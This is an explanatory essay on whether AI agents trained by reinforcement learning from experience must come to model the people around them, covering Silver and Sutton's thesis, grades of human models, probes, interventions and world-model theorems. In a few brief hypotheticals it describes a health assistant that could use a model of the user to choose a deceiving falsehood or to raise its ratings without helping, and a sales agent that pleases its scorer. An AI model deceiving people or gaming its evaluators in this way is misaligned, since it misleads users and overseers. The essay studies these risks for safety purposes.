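# Does Learning from Real-World Experience Force AI Agents to Model the Humans Around Them?

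## Learning from experience and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and error. A system acts, observes what follows, and adjusts itself to obtain more of a numerical reward. Today's best-known AI systems learned first from human data, meaning text, demonstrations and ratings that people produced. Some researchers expect future systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows.

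Most of the environments where such a system would be useful contain people, and many of the rewards researchers have proposed come from people. So the system may learn to predict people even if it never reads anything a person wrote, and whether or not its designers want it to. Does training on experience force it to learn this, and under what conditions?

Some safety researchers hope that learning from real-world experience doesn't always force AI agents to model the people around them. A system that predicts people badly would have trouble deceiving them or gaming their checks on its work, but it might still be very good at designing a battery.

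### A health assistant that learns from sleep data

In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton use a health assistant as a running example. The assistant connects to a user's watch, tracks sleep, activity and diet over many months, and sends advice.

The assistant is the *agent*. Its *environment* is everything outside it that its actions can affect or its sensors can detect, including the watch, the bedroom and the user. Data from the watch are its *observations*, and the messages it sends are its *actions*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to pick the next action. After three bad nights, the policy might assign probability 0.7 to suggesting an earlier bedtime, 0.2 to suggesting a walk and 0.1 to sending nothing. Each morning the assistant receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose the designers set it to the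 number of hours the user slept beyond six.

One good night is not the goal, though. The agent should act so as to make the total of future rewards large, and RL usually gives less weight to rewards that lie further off:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the next morning's reward and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value function* $V(s)$ estimates this total for each situation $s$ in which the agent may find itself. An agent can learn it from experience with temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton published in 1988. After each step the agent takes the reward that came, adds its discounted estimate for the new situation $s'$, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards the result:

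$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose the estimate for "three bad nights" is 5. The agent suggests an earlier bedtime, the user sleeps seven and a half hours, and the estimate for the new situation is 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fresh figure is $1.5 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.9$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the old estimate rises from 5 to 5.19 without anyone having to judge the agent's message.

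A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. With one, the agent can compare possible messages before sending any. In Silver and Sutton's version, the assistant considers recommending a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model predicts how the user's heart rate or sleep might change afterwards, as well as the user's future dialogue with the assistant.

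Predicting dialogue plainly involves predicting a person, and predicting sleep does too, though less obviously. The assistant can influence sleep only by sending messages, which the user may read or ignore, believe or doubt, or follow for two evenings and then drop. Any link between messages and hours of sleep depends on those reactions. The agent may still learn little about them, perhaps only that messages at nine work better than messages at eleven, and not why the user stays up.

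### The case for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton wrote their essay as a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but that in mathematics, coding and science, the human data that could still improve a strong system is running out. That data also doesn't contain theorems nobody has found. Any replacement has to get better as the agent gets better, as data from the agent's own experience does.

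Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that learning from experience can take a system beyond the human data it started with, but weaker evidence about agents in the open world, because a formal proving system checks every step exactly and involves no people.

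Silver and Sutton concede that earlier RL systems mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft II in simulators with clear rewards, but the approach did not carry over to open-ended problems where no one can write the reward down precisely. The field switched to language models because human text covers an enormous range of tasks. Silver and Sutton argue that the switch sacrificed systems' ability to discover things for themselves, and they propose four changes intended to restore it while keeping the range.

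The agent would learn from one long stream of experience, whereas a chatbot mostly starts over with each question. The health assistant would follow the same user for months or years, and it could accept a worse week now in exchange for better sleep in the spring.

The agent's actions and observations would be grounded in its environment, whereas language models have mostly exchanged text with a user. Silver and Sutton have in mind agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, call other programs directly, point a telescope, or run a robotic arm in a laboratory. The user would be one part of the environment among many, rather than the only thing the agent interacts with.

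Rewards would also be grounded, meaning that they would measure the consequences of the agent's actions. Almost anything measurable could serve, from resting heart rate to profit. Language models typically learn instead from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. For example, an expert marks a piece of health advice good or bad before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate.

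Finally, an agent would plan by reasoning about its experience, and not only in human terms. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through animism, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. A world model provides that contact because its failed predictions are visible. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which they admit may make the systems harder to interpret.

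People are still part of the agent's experience after all of these changes. A stream that lasts for years gives the agent far more observations of one person than any single conversation could. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that "experience and human data are not exact opposites." Their example is a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though human interaction is part of that experience. Most dogs know what it means when someone picks up the lead, without having learned about people from text.

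### Three doors

People can enter an agent's training through its environment, through its reward, and through the data on which it trained before it ever acted.

To an agent, people are like everything else in its environment, a source of regularities that may or may not matter for the reward. Silver and Sutton expect these regularities to matter, and they list among the safety benefits of experience an agent's ability to recognise when its behaviour is causing human concern or distress and to change course. An agent could hardly do that without predicting people to some degree, so this part of the thesis relies on a capacity that some safety researchers would like to leave out of agents.

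The reward can come from people even when it is grounded. A user who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe beforehand supplies a prejudgement. Both rewards depend on a person's opinion. Silver and Sutton also describe a two-level scheme in which the reward function is itself a neural network. The agent pursues measured signals such as heart rate and sleep at the lower level, and the user's feedback adjusts which signals count and how much at the upper level. The user's satisfaction therefore shapes the reward even when the reward is calculated only from a watch's readings.

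A language model learns from its initial data by predicting text. What a writer says next depends on what the writer knows and wants, so information about the writer helps the model predict well. An agent built on such a model therefore has a great deal of information about people before its first action. The amount depends on the data. People also wrote AlphaProof's first hundred thousand proofs, but a formal proof contains little information about its author beyond what that person thought worth proving.

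The ways people can enter an agent's learning are independent of one another, and AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had none of them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. People had invented the games and designers had chosen them, but no person's behaviour, opinion or writing reached the program while it learned.

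| System | People in the environment | Reward from people | Human data before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | No | None |
| AlphaProof | No | No | Formal proofs |
| Health assistant built on a language model | Yes | In part | Text on every subject |
| Health assistant trained from scratch | Yes | In part | None |

The two health assistants differ only in their initial data. Suppose that after a year both predict accurately when the user will ignore advice. The assistant built on a language model may have learned to do this from novels, forum posts and medical case notes, so its success is not evidence that experience taught it the skill. The assistant trained from scratch, meaning without first learning from human text or demonstrations, can only have learned it by acting and observing. Whether experience alone forces agents to model people is therefore a question about agents trained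 from scratch. Even if such an agent learns the skill, that does not prove it had to, because another agent might have obtained the same reward without it.

Agents built on language models already have models of humans, so the question for them is different: whether further RL training improves those models, leaves them unused or degrades them. Silver and Sutton's thesis covers both kinds of agent. They want agents to learn mostly from experience, which still allows initial training on human data, and they suggest that an agent could use a language model's computations while planning.

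### Who is pursuing the thesis

Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without human data altogether. He launched it in London in 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The British state invested through the British Business Bank and Sovereign AI, a government fund that describes the goal as "systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data". In September the company gave six senior hires the title of cofounder. Four of them had worked with Silver at DeepMind, and Kahn notes that three of those four helped build AlphaStar, the 2019 system that beat top human players at StarCraft II.

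*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, gives the clearest account of the method. Both are investors at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, so they have a stake in the outcome. Ineffable Intelligence is building what Silver calls a superlearner, which is meant to discover all its knowledge from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. When NVIDIA began building training infrastructure with the company, it published a statement in which Silver said that researchers had largely solved the problem of making systems that know what humans already know. He considers it harder to make systems that discover new knowledge for themselves.

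Huang and Lin cite Go as a precedent. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by self-play (training against copies of itself), and the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to above 5,000. The result shows that human data can be unnecessary, and perhaps a hindrance, in a game with exact rules and a clear winner. The case of the sleeping user has neither. Stanciuc reported that Ineffable had no product as of June 2026, so its plan to learn from scratch on open-ended problems had not yet been realized.

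In that plan, Huang and Lin's agent learns "in a world built to teach it", and NVIDIA likewise writes of models that learn through simulation and experience. If the designers put no people into the simulation, the agent meets none until somebody deploys it among them. Keeping people out may be hard, though. Huang and Lin name language first among the inventions that a superlearner might rediscover, and it's difficult to see how a language would arise with nobody to talk to. The agent could talk to other artificial agents, but their language need not resemble any that people speak.

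Sutton took a different route in July 2026, when he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and holds that run-time experience, not a curated dataset, creates and maintains intelligence. The abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, outlines an agent that has a world model, plans, keeps learning in every component, and continually constructs its own abstractions. The lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

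The design is based on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which they explain in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The hypothesis is that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". An agent built this way would keep learning wherever it was deployed, and the people there would become part of its experience without anyone deciding that they should. But it would have too little capacity to represent everything around it. A model of those people would use capacity that could go to something else, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on the reward.

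## What counts as a model of a human

A model of the people around an agent could be a table of how many take the lift each hour, or an account of what one of them wants and is trying to hide. Safety researchers have used the same term for both.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, defines human models by how designers obtain them. The term covers models that designers derive from expressions of human values, such as what people say they prefer, what they do and what they approve of, or from the processes that produce those expressions. It also covers models or imitations of other parts of human thought or behaviour, which designers usually build in the hope of eventually satisfying people's preferences.

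Kumar and Garrabrant's own example is a model that predicts whether people will say yes or no to the description of an outcome. A program that copies a surgeon's hand movements or a simulation of human reasoning would also qualify. If observed behaviour includes shopping, a supermarket's forecast of milk sales might qualify too. This breadth did little harm to their purpose, which was to encourage designs that contain as little information about people as possible. It's a bigger problem when asking whether experience forces an agent to model people. An agent that stocks the shelves clearly has to forecast milk sales, but it's much less obvious that it must learn what the shoppers believe.

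### Four grades of human model

We can divide human models into four grades according to what they predict. The health assistant that learns from a user's sleep data could have any of them.

| Grade | What it captures | What the health assistant might have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate model | Only statistical traces of people | Users sleep less on Fridays |
| Response model | How people react to the agent's own actions | Messages at nine work better than messages at eleven |
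| Mental-state model | What a person believes, wants or intends | The user stays up because it is the only quiet hour of the day |
| Evaluator model | How the people who judge or reward the agent will judge | The user gives high ratings to gentle advice, whether or not it works |

With an aggregate model, the assistant can prepare for what people will do anyway. For example, it can expect a short night's sleep on Friday, but it can't tell whether sending a message would lengthen that sleep.

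A response model lets the assistant compare messages by their predicted effects on the user, so it can influence the user on purpose. The assistant can do this without representing why a message works. But the model's predictions are based on past reactions, so they may fail when the user's circumstances change.

A mental-state model is more likely to still predict correctly after such a change. If the assistant represents the user's wish for a quiet hour, it can predict that the user will go to bed earlier while the children are away, even if that has never happened before. It could also use that model to work out which false statement would get the user to go to bed.

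An evaluator model predicts what people will approve of, including when that differs from what benefits them. The assistant could use such a model to raise its ratings without improving anyone's sleep.

A model can meet one of these grades without meeting the earlier ones. Kumar and Garrabrant's yes-or-no model is an evaluator model, but it might work by matching phrases that people tend to like, without representing what anyone believes. Experimental evidence that an agent has one grade of model therefore doesn't establish that it has the others.

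### Measuring how much a system models people

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, proposed rating human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, arguing that binary thinking about it leads people to say too many wrong things. Shah's main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, and much less on who supplies the feedback in training. A physics system would score low and a marketing system high. If people also gave feedback on how the physics system reached its results, that might multiply its information about humans by ten, a number Shah admitted to making up. In sales or marketing, the same feedback would add perhaps 1%.

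The scale has no unit, so two people could disagree about whether a system scores 3 or 6 with no way to settle it. Garrabrant suggested something that can in principle be calculated, the *mutual information* between what is inside a system and what humans do. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $M$ and $H$ it is

$$I(M;H) = \sum_{m,h} p(m,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,h)}{p(m)\,p(h)}$$

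and the unit is the bit.

Suppose a controller cools an office building. A variable $M$ inside it is either high or low, and the building $H$ is either full or empty. All four values come up half the time, and the variable matches the building nine times in ten:

| | Building full | Building empty |
|---|---|---|
| Variable high | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Variable low | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the variable were unrelated to whether the building is full, every cell would contain 0.25. The two matching cells contribute $2 \times 0.45 \times \log_2 (0.45/0.25) \approx 0.76$, and the two mismatched cells contribute $2 \times 0.05 \times \log_2 (0.05/0.25) \approx -0.23$. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits, roughly half of the 1 bit that knowing for certain whether the building is full would provide.

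A sales agent might have a variable for whether a customer believes the price will rise tomorrow. If that variable is right as often as the controller's, the probabilities are the same and the mutual information is again 0.53 bits. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a demand curve from a *theory of mind*, psychologists' term for the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. A demand curve can even score higher. A system that forecasts crowds in forty shops, each as accurately as the controller does and each independent of the rest, has about 21 bits. A wall clock also shares information with the number of people in an office, although it doesn't model any of them.

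Measuring mutual information with people's beliefs, instead of their behaviour, doesn't solve this, because people are usually right about ordinary facts. Suppose a program tracks which of two equally likely depots a parcel is in, and a customer's belief about the parcel's location is correct 95% of the time. The program shares about 0.71 bits with the customer's belief even if it has no data about the customer.

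A score near zero is more informative, because a system in which nothing shares information with anything people do or think has no human model of any grade. Kumar and Garrabrant also had a narrower use for the measure. They worried about mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, and the form of that information doesn't much matter for this purpose.

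### Hard cases

The cooling controller learns that the load rises at eight on weekdays. This is a simple aggregate model, because it may need only a clock and a calendar. On a public holiday it will cool empty rooms. But suppose that people open the windows whenever the controller lets a floor warm up, and that removing the hot air takes more energy than the controller saved. A controller that learns to predict this has a response model, even if it only observes temperatures and has no variable for a person.

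A car that predicts a pedestrian's path by extending it at walking speed has an aggregate model too, even though it is predicting one person. It has learned how people move on average, and it might treat a rolling ball in much the same way. If it predicts that the pedestrian will wait when the car keeps its speed and cross when the car slows down, it has a response model. A car that brakes for someone looking at a phone might represent that the person hasn't noticed it, which would be a mental-state model, or it might have learned only that people with bent heads often step into the road. These two cases are harder to tell apart, because the car would brake at the same moment in both on almost every street.

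A sales agent needs a response model to choose between offers, and a mental-state model would help it handle objections that no customer has raised before. Whether it also needs an evaluator model depends on where its reward comes from. If the reward comes from the sale, predicting the customer's reaction also predicts the reward, so a separate evaluator model is unnecessary. If a manager scores the transcripts, the agent could learn to please the manager without making sales.

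Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. Sudoku setters, for example, normally publish only grids with a single solution, so a solver can save time by rejecting any pattern that would allow two. A program that learns this trick from thousands of grids has an aggregate model of setters, while one that answers an exam question by working out which mistake the examiner hoped to provoke has a mental-state model. Neither program needs a response model, because the author finished writing before the program began.

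### Behavioural tests

Developmental psychologists have long had to infer what children represent from their behavior. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of this research, describes their classic false-belief test, the Sally-Anne task. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

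In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues gave a version of this test to a neural network called ToMnet. ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a summary of its character, makes a second summary from the current episode, and uses both to predict what the agent will do. The agents were RL programs moving around small grids. Each agent had to reach a subgoal and then collect its preferred object, and it could see only the 5-by-5 square around itself. One time in ten, the objects swapped places just as the agent reached the subgoal. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed.

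ToMnet could see the whole grid, including the swaps that the agent missed. After training on 40 agents, it predicted that 40 new agents would react to nearby swaps but largely carry on as usual after distant ones. It learned this pattern even when its training data contained no swaps, though it tended to overestimate how much a distant swap would affect an agent.

This doesn't prove that ToMnet represented beliefs. A rule that objects more than two squares away don't affect the next move would produce much the same predictions. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) call using such rules behaviour reading, as opposed to mind reading, and argue in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* that most non-verbal tests can't distinguish the two.

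The best available remedy, in their view, is the *goggles test*. An animal first tries two barriers that look alike except for their colour, and learns that it can see through only one. Later it watches another individual behind one of the barriers. That individual's behaviour gives no clue about what they can see, so the animal has to draw on its own experience. Human infants have passed a version of this test at 18 months, and great apes have passed some versions.

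Lonardo and colleagues tested whether 92 pet dogs would use their own experience of screens hidden inside coloured tunnels to judge what a person could see. The dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through. But they were no more likely to follow an experimenter's gaze when she was looking through the transparent screen, and when they stole food, they did not go first to the place she couldn't see. Dogs, which Silver and Sutton use as an example of learning from experience, do react to whether a person's eyes are open and which way the person is facing, but they may need only a response model to do this. The result doesn't rule out that dogs represent what people see, since they could do so and still fail to apply their own experience of the screens to someone else.

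Researchers could give a goggles test to an agent trained from scratch, as long as it has its own camera and learns about the barriers while nobody else is there. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes another option, which is to test how a model adapts to new tasks. Researchers suppose that the model represents some state of the world, give it examples of a new task whose answers depend only on that state, and see how it generalizes from them. In a test for a model of a human, the state could be what a bystander believes. An agent that learned the task quickly might still have worked out the belief for the first time during the test.

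A good score on a theory-of-mind test is also weak evidence that an agent can use its inferences. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, studied coordinators that act on what they infer about their teammates. If acting on a correct inference gains one point and acting on a wrong one loses three, the coordinator has to be right more than 75% of the time to benefit from acting. Observers also tend to misread the same teammates. The error rate was 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that three observers all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. Low scores can also be misleading. In one task, an accuracy threshold rejected trained classifiers in 33 of 35 cases where using them would have helped.

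### Probes

A lookup table could predict every board in a game of tic-tac-toe, and it would be odd to say that the table had a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use this example to argue for a definition based on a network's internals. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ what the network observes of it, and $f_1(\alpha(w))$ the resulting *activations*, which are the numbers passing through the network. Let $\varphi(w)$ be some simple fact about the world. The network contains a model of that fact if there is a simple function $g$ for which, at least approximately,

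$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

The function $g$ is called a *probe*. It is usually linear, and researchers train it on examples where they already know the fact.

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron showed whether the review was positive or negative, and they describe this neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. By the definitions used here, it is a tiny mental-state model. Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. First, an equally simple function must not be able to read the modeled fact straight from the input, because then the network has learned nothing. Second, the fact must not already be part of the output, because a network trained to report sentiment would be expected to represent it internally.

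Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used probes on agents that had learned from task reward alone. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Their partners were other programs, some quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. At the start of an episode, a probe on the agent's memory predicted the partner's speed no better than one trained on random numbers, but it became more accurate as the agent gained experience of the partner. Probes were much less accurate on agents that had no control over their partner's job. Because the speeds helped the agent decide which job to give its partner, this information looks like part of a response model, but it doesn't show that the agents represented what a partner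 believed or wanted.

One comparison shows why probe results need careful interpretation. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents with a single, unchanging partner. These agents had never needed to tell fast partners from slow ones, yet a probe could read new partners' speeds from the agents' memory, and did so better than from the memory of agents without control. Presumably traces of what the partner did stay in the memory whether or not the agent uses them. Li and colleagues warn more generally that when a network has many activations, some linear function of them will probably match a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

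Probes can also miss a model that is there. A linear probe may fail if the network encodes the variable nonlinearly, and researchers can only probe for variables they have thought of. They have often used probes on language models. Prompted false-belief tests on these models had given mixed results, and *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) examines their internal representations instead.

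### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers can change the variable and see whether the network's output changes. When researchers fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes the same kind of test on networks that solve a Rubik's cube. The researchers replaced a network's representation of one cube with that of another and counted how often its next move suited the second cube. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports interventions on learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong, which confirmed that the simulators use the game state that probes find in them.

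Unlike the previous examples, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies individuals that interact. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict two simple artificial agents. Each agent had a hidden state and received the other's actions as input. Probes recovered the network's estimate of each agent's state almost perfectly, and the two estimates occupied separate parts of the activations. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with an estimate from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the substitute implied. So the network was using a separate model of each agent, though the agents' hidden states were far simpler than a person's mental states.

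Representing agents separately takes far fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues had agents pass messages around a circle. With five agents, a joint representation could need up to 59,048 dimensions, while separate ones need at most 40. This advantage can disappear when the network receives less data about the agents. In a process where separate estimates needed 8 dimensions, an ideal predictor had to track about 22 when one agent's actions were left out of the data, because it could no longer track the two agents' states separately. A network that receives data on only part of what people do might therefore predict their behavior without keeping a separate record of any one person, and researchers would have no single estimate to overwrite.

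An intervention can fail even when a model is present. Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer every process they tried. Li and colleagues note that a transformer may write the same information at several layers, so a change at one layer may have no effect.

Combining an intervention with the Sally-Anne task would give better evidence of a mental-state model than either would alone. In the task, the marble is in Anne's box, but Sally believes it is in her basket. Researchers would find the activations that seem to encode Sally's belief and change them so that they encode a belief that the marble is in a drawer. If the network represents her belief, it should now predict that Sally will open the drawer, while still estimating that the marble is in the box.

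To find those activations, researchers need examples where they know what someone believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues could get these by training their artificial agents to report where they thought each object was. They acknowledge that people give much less of this information. With real people, researchers would have to arrange scenes that leave little doubt about what a person believes, for example by moving the marble while Sally is out of the room.

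## Proofs that capable agents contain models of their environment

One short argument that experience forces agents to model people starts from the premise that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment. People are part of the environment, so any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of people.

Researchers have proved several versions of the first premise, and the second is plainly true of a factory or a hospital. But the proofs use "capable", "model" and "environment" in narrow technical senses, and how much we can conclude about people from the argument depends on those senses.

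### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a paper whose title is its conclusion. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If the title were true as it stands, an agent that kept a factory running smoothly would have to be a model of the factory, including its staff.

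The proof supports a much weaker claim. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, it relies on several strong assumptions and shows only that the best regulator always takes the same action in the same state. The "model" is just a list of the action taken in each state, and every action on the list may be the same. Suppose a machine runs most steadily when nobody touches it. The best regulator is then a controller that never does anything, so this controller counts as a model of the machine and its operator, although it contains no information about either.

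### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume a more demanding kind of competence, in which the agent must succeed at a wide range of goals. They prove that such an agent's choices reveal how its environment behaves.

They describe the environment as a *controlled Markov process*. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, through the transition probabilities

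$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a)$$

Suppose a factory agent can alert a human operator when a machine stops, and the operator restarts the machine after 80% of alerts. If $s$ is "machine stopped", $a$ is "send an alert" and $s'$ is "machine running", then the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after $a$ is 0.8. A world model in this setting is an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every such probability, with a limit on its error.

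The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always tell which one it is in, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting simple ones in sequence. A goal's *depth* is the number of simple goals in its sequence. They also join sequences with "or", so that completing any one of them achieves the goal.

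In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that each have to succeed, or find an engineer and alert them. A good robot weighs the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer. The second option is complete once the robot has alerted the engineer, so the robot only has to predict where engineers are, not what they do next. An aggregate model would be enough for that. If the goal were a working machine, the engineer's reaction would matter too.

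Real agents sometimes fail, and the theorem allows for this with a *failure rate* $\delta$, which is a form of regret. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

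To extract the operator's 0.8, researchers give the agent an either-or goal. Its first action commits it to either at most $k$ of the next $N$ alerts leading to a restart, or more than $k$. It must then send the $N$ alerts, waiting each time until the machine has stopped again. It can't influence the count after its first action, so its choice is a bet on how the operator will respond. The researchers repeat the goal with increasing $k$ and note where the agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$".

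With two alerts, the agent should bet on more at $k=0$, because the chance of at least one restart is 0.96. At $k=1$, the chance of more than one restart is 0.64 and the chance of one or none is 0.36. Since 0.36 is less than 80% of 0.64, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must still bet on more. At $k=2$ it has to switch, because two alerts can't produce more than two restarts. Dividing the switching point by the number of alerts gives an estimate of 2/2 = 1, which is 0.2 too high.

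Fifty alerts give a much better estimate. The chance of at most 39 restarts is 0.42 and the chance of at most 40 is 0.56, so an agent that always makes the better bet switches at 40. The estimate is then 40/50, which is exactly 0.8.

If $P$ is the true probability, the general bound is

$$\text{error} \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{P(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the depth of the goal. Each alert adds two simple goals and the opening commitment adds one, so $N$ alerts make a goal of depth $2N+1$. With $P=0.8$ and $\delta=0.2$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.32/3.2} \approx 0.32$ for two alerts ($n=5$) and $\sqrt{0.32/80} \approx 0.06$ for fifty ($n=101$). An agent this competent at goals of depth 101 must therefore contain an estimate of the operator's response rate that is accurate to within about six percentage points, however its designers built or trained it.

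The result also applies to agents that perform poorly, if their goals are deep enough. With $\delta=0.9$, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at $n=801$ the bound is again about 0.06.

However, the theorem may not guarantee that an agent models rare behaviour. Suppose the operator responds to one alert in a hundred by hitting the emergency stop, which could be the human reaction that matters most for safety. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.2$, the error bound is about 0.016. This is larger than the 0.01 probability of a stop, so the agent may contain no information that the operator ever uses the emergency stop.

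Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals with a maximum depth of 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, the researchers had designed these agents to plan with a learned model, so the experiment is evidence that researchers can recover a model from choices alone, but it does not test whether an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

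As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also doesn't establish that an agent uses its world model to plan. The information has to be somewhere in the agent's activations, because the activations determine its choices. But extracting it might take dozens of queries, whereas Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple function that reads it directly from the activations.

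### Agents with narrower abilities

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, put no limits on any single transition probability. Suppose the factory agent can send an alert or sound a siren, and all that matters is whether the machine is running a moment later. It should send the alert if alerts work 80% of the time and sirens 30%, but also if alerts work 8% of the time and sirens 3%.

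This exception is less useful than it seems for keeping an agent from modeling people. The agent still has to rank the alert above the siren, and that ranking depends on how the operator reacts. The ranking is therefore a crude model of the operator's reactions, like the health assistant's rule that messages at nine work better than messages at eleven.

Most agents do look ahead, but few have to achieve goals like the ones in the proof. It's hard to imagine a factory that wants at most 40 of its next 50 alerts to work. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider these goals unnatural and study the more usual case of an agent that maximises one reward. They calculate the mutual information between the environment and the optimal policy, treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely beforehand.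 For an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, it is exactly

$$I = n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

whatever the reward is, as long as some states earn more than others. In almost every environment, one action is best in each state, and picking one action out of $m$ takes $\log_2 m$ bits.

If the factory agent can wait, send an alert, sound the siren or call a supervisor, its choice when the machine has stopped supplies 2 bits of information. That choice depends partly on the operator, but also on the supervisor and whatever happens afterwards, so nobody could work out from it that the operator answers 80% of alerts. An agent with a single job must therefore contain information about which action is best, but not necessarily the separate facts about people that make it best.

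An agent's own habits can also reduce what it has to predict. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden switch that gives only noisy readings. One action resets the switch at random, and another leaves it where it is. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further reading of an untouched switch slightly changes the odds of which position it is in. But if a simple controller never leaves the switch alone more than twice before resetting it, a model that covers only that controller's sequences of actions needs finitely many states.

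Similarly, a factory agent that always calls the supervisor after two unanswered alerts doesn't need to predict how the operator would react to a tenth, because it never sends one. Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent would need to make that prediction, because it must be ready for goals that involve sending fifty alerts.

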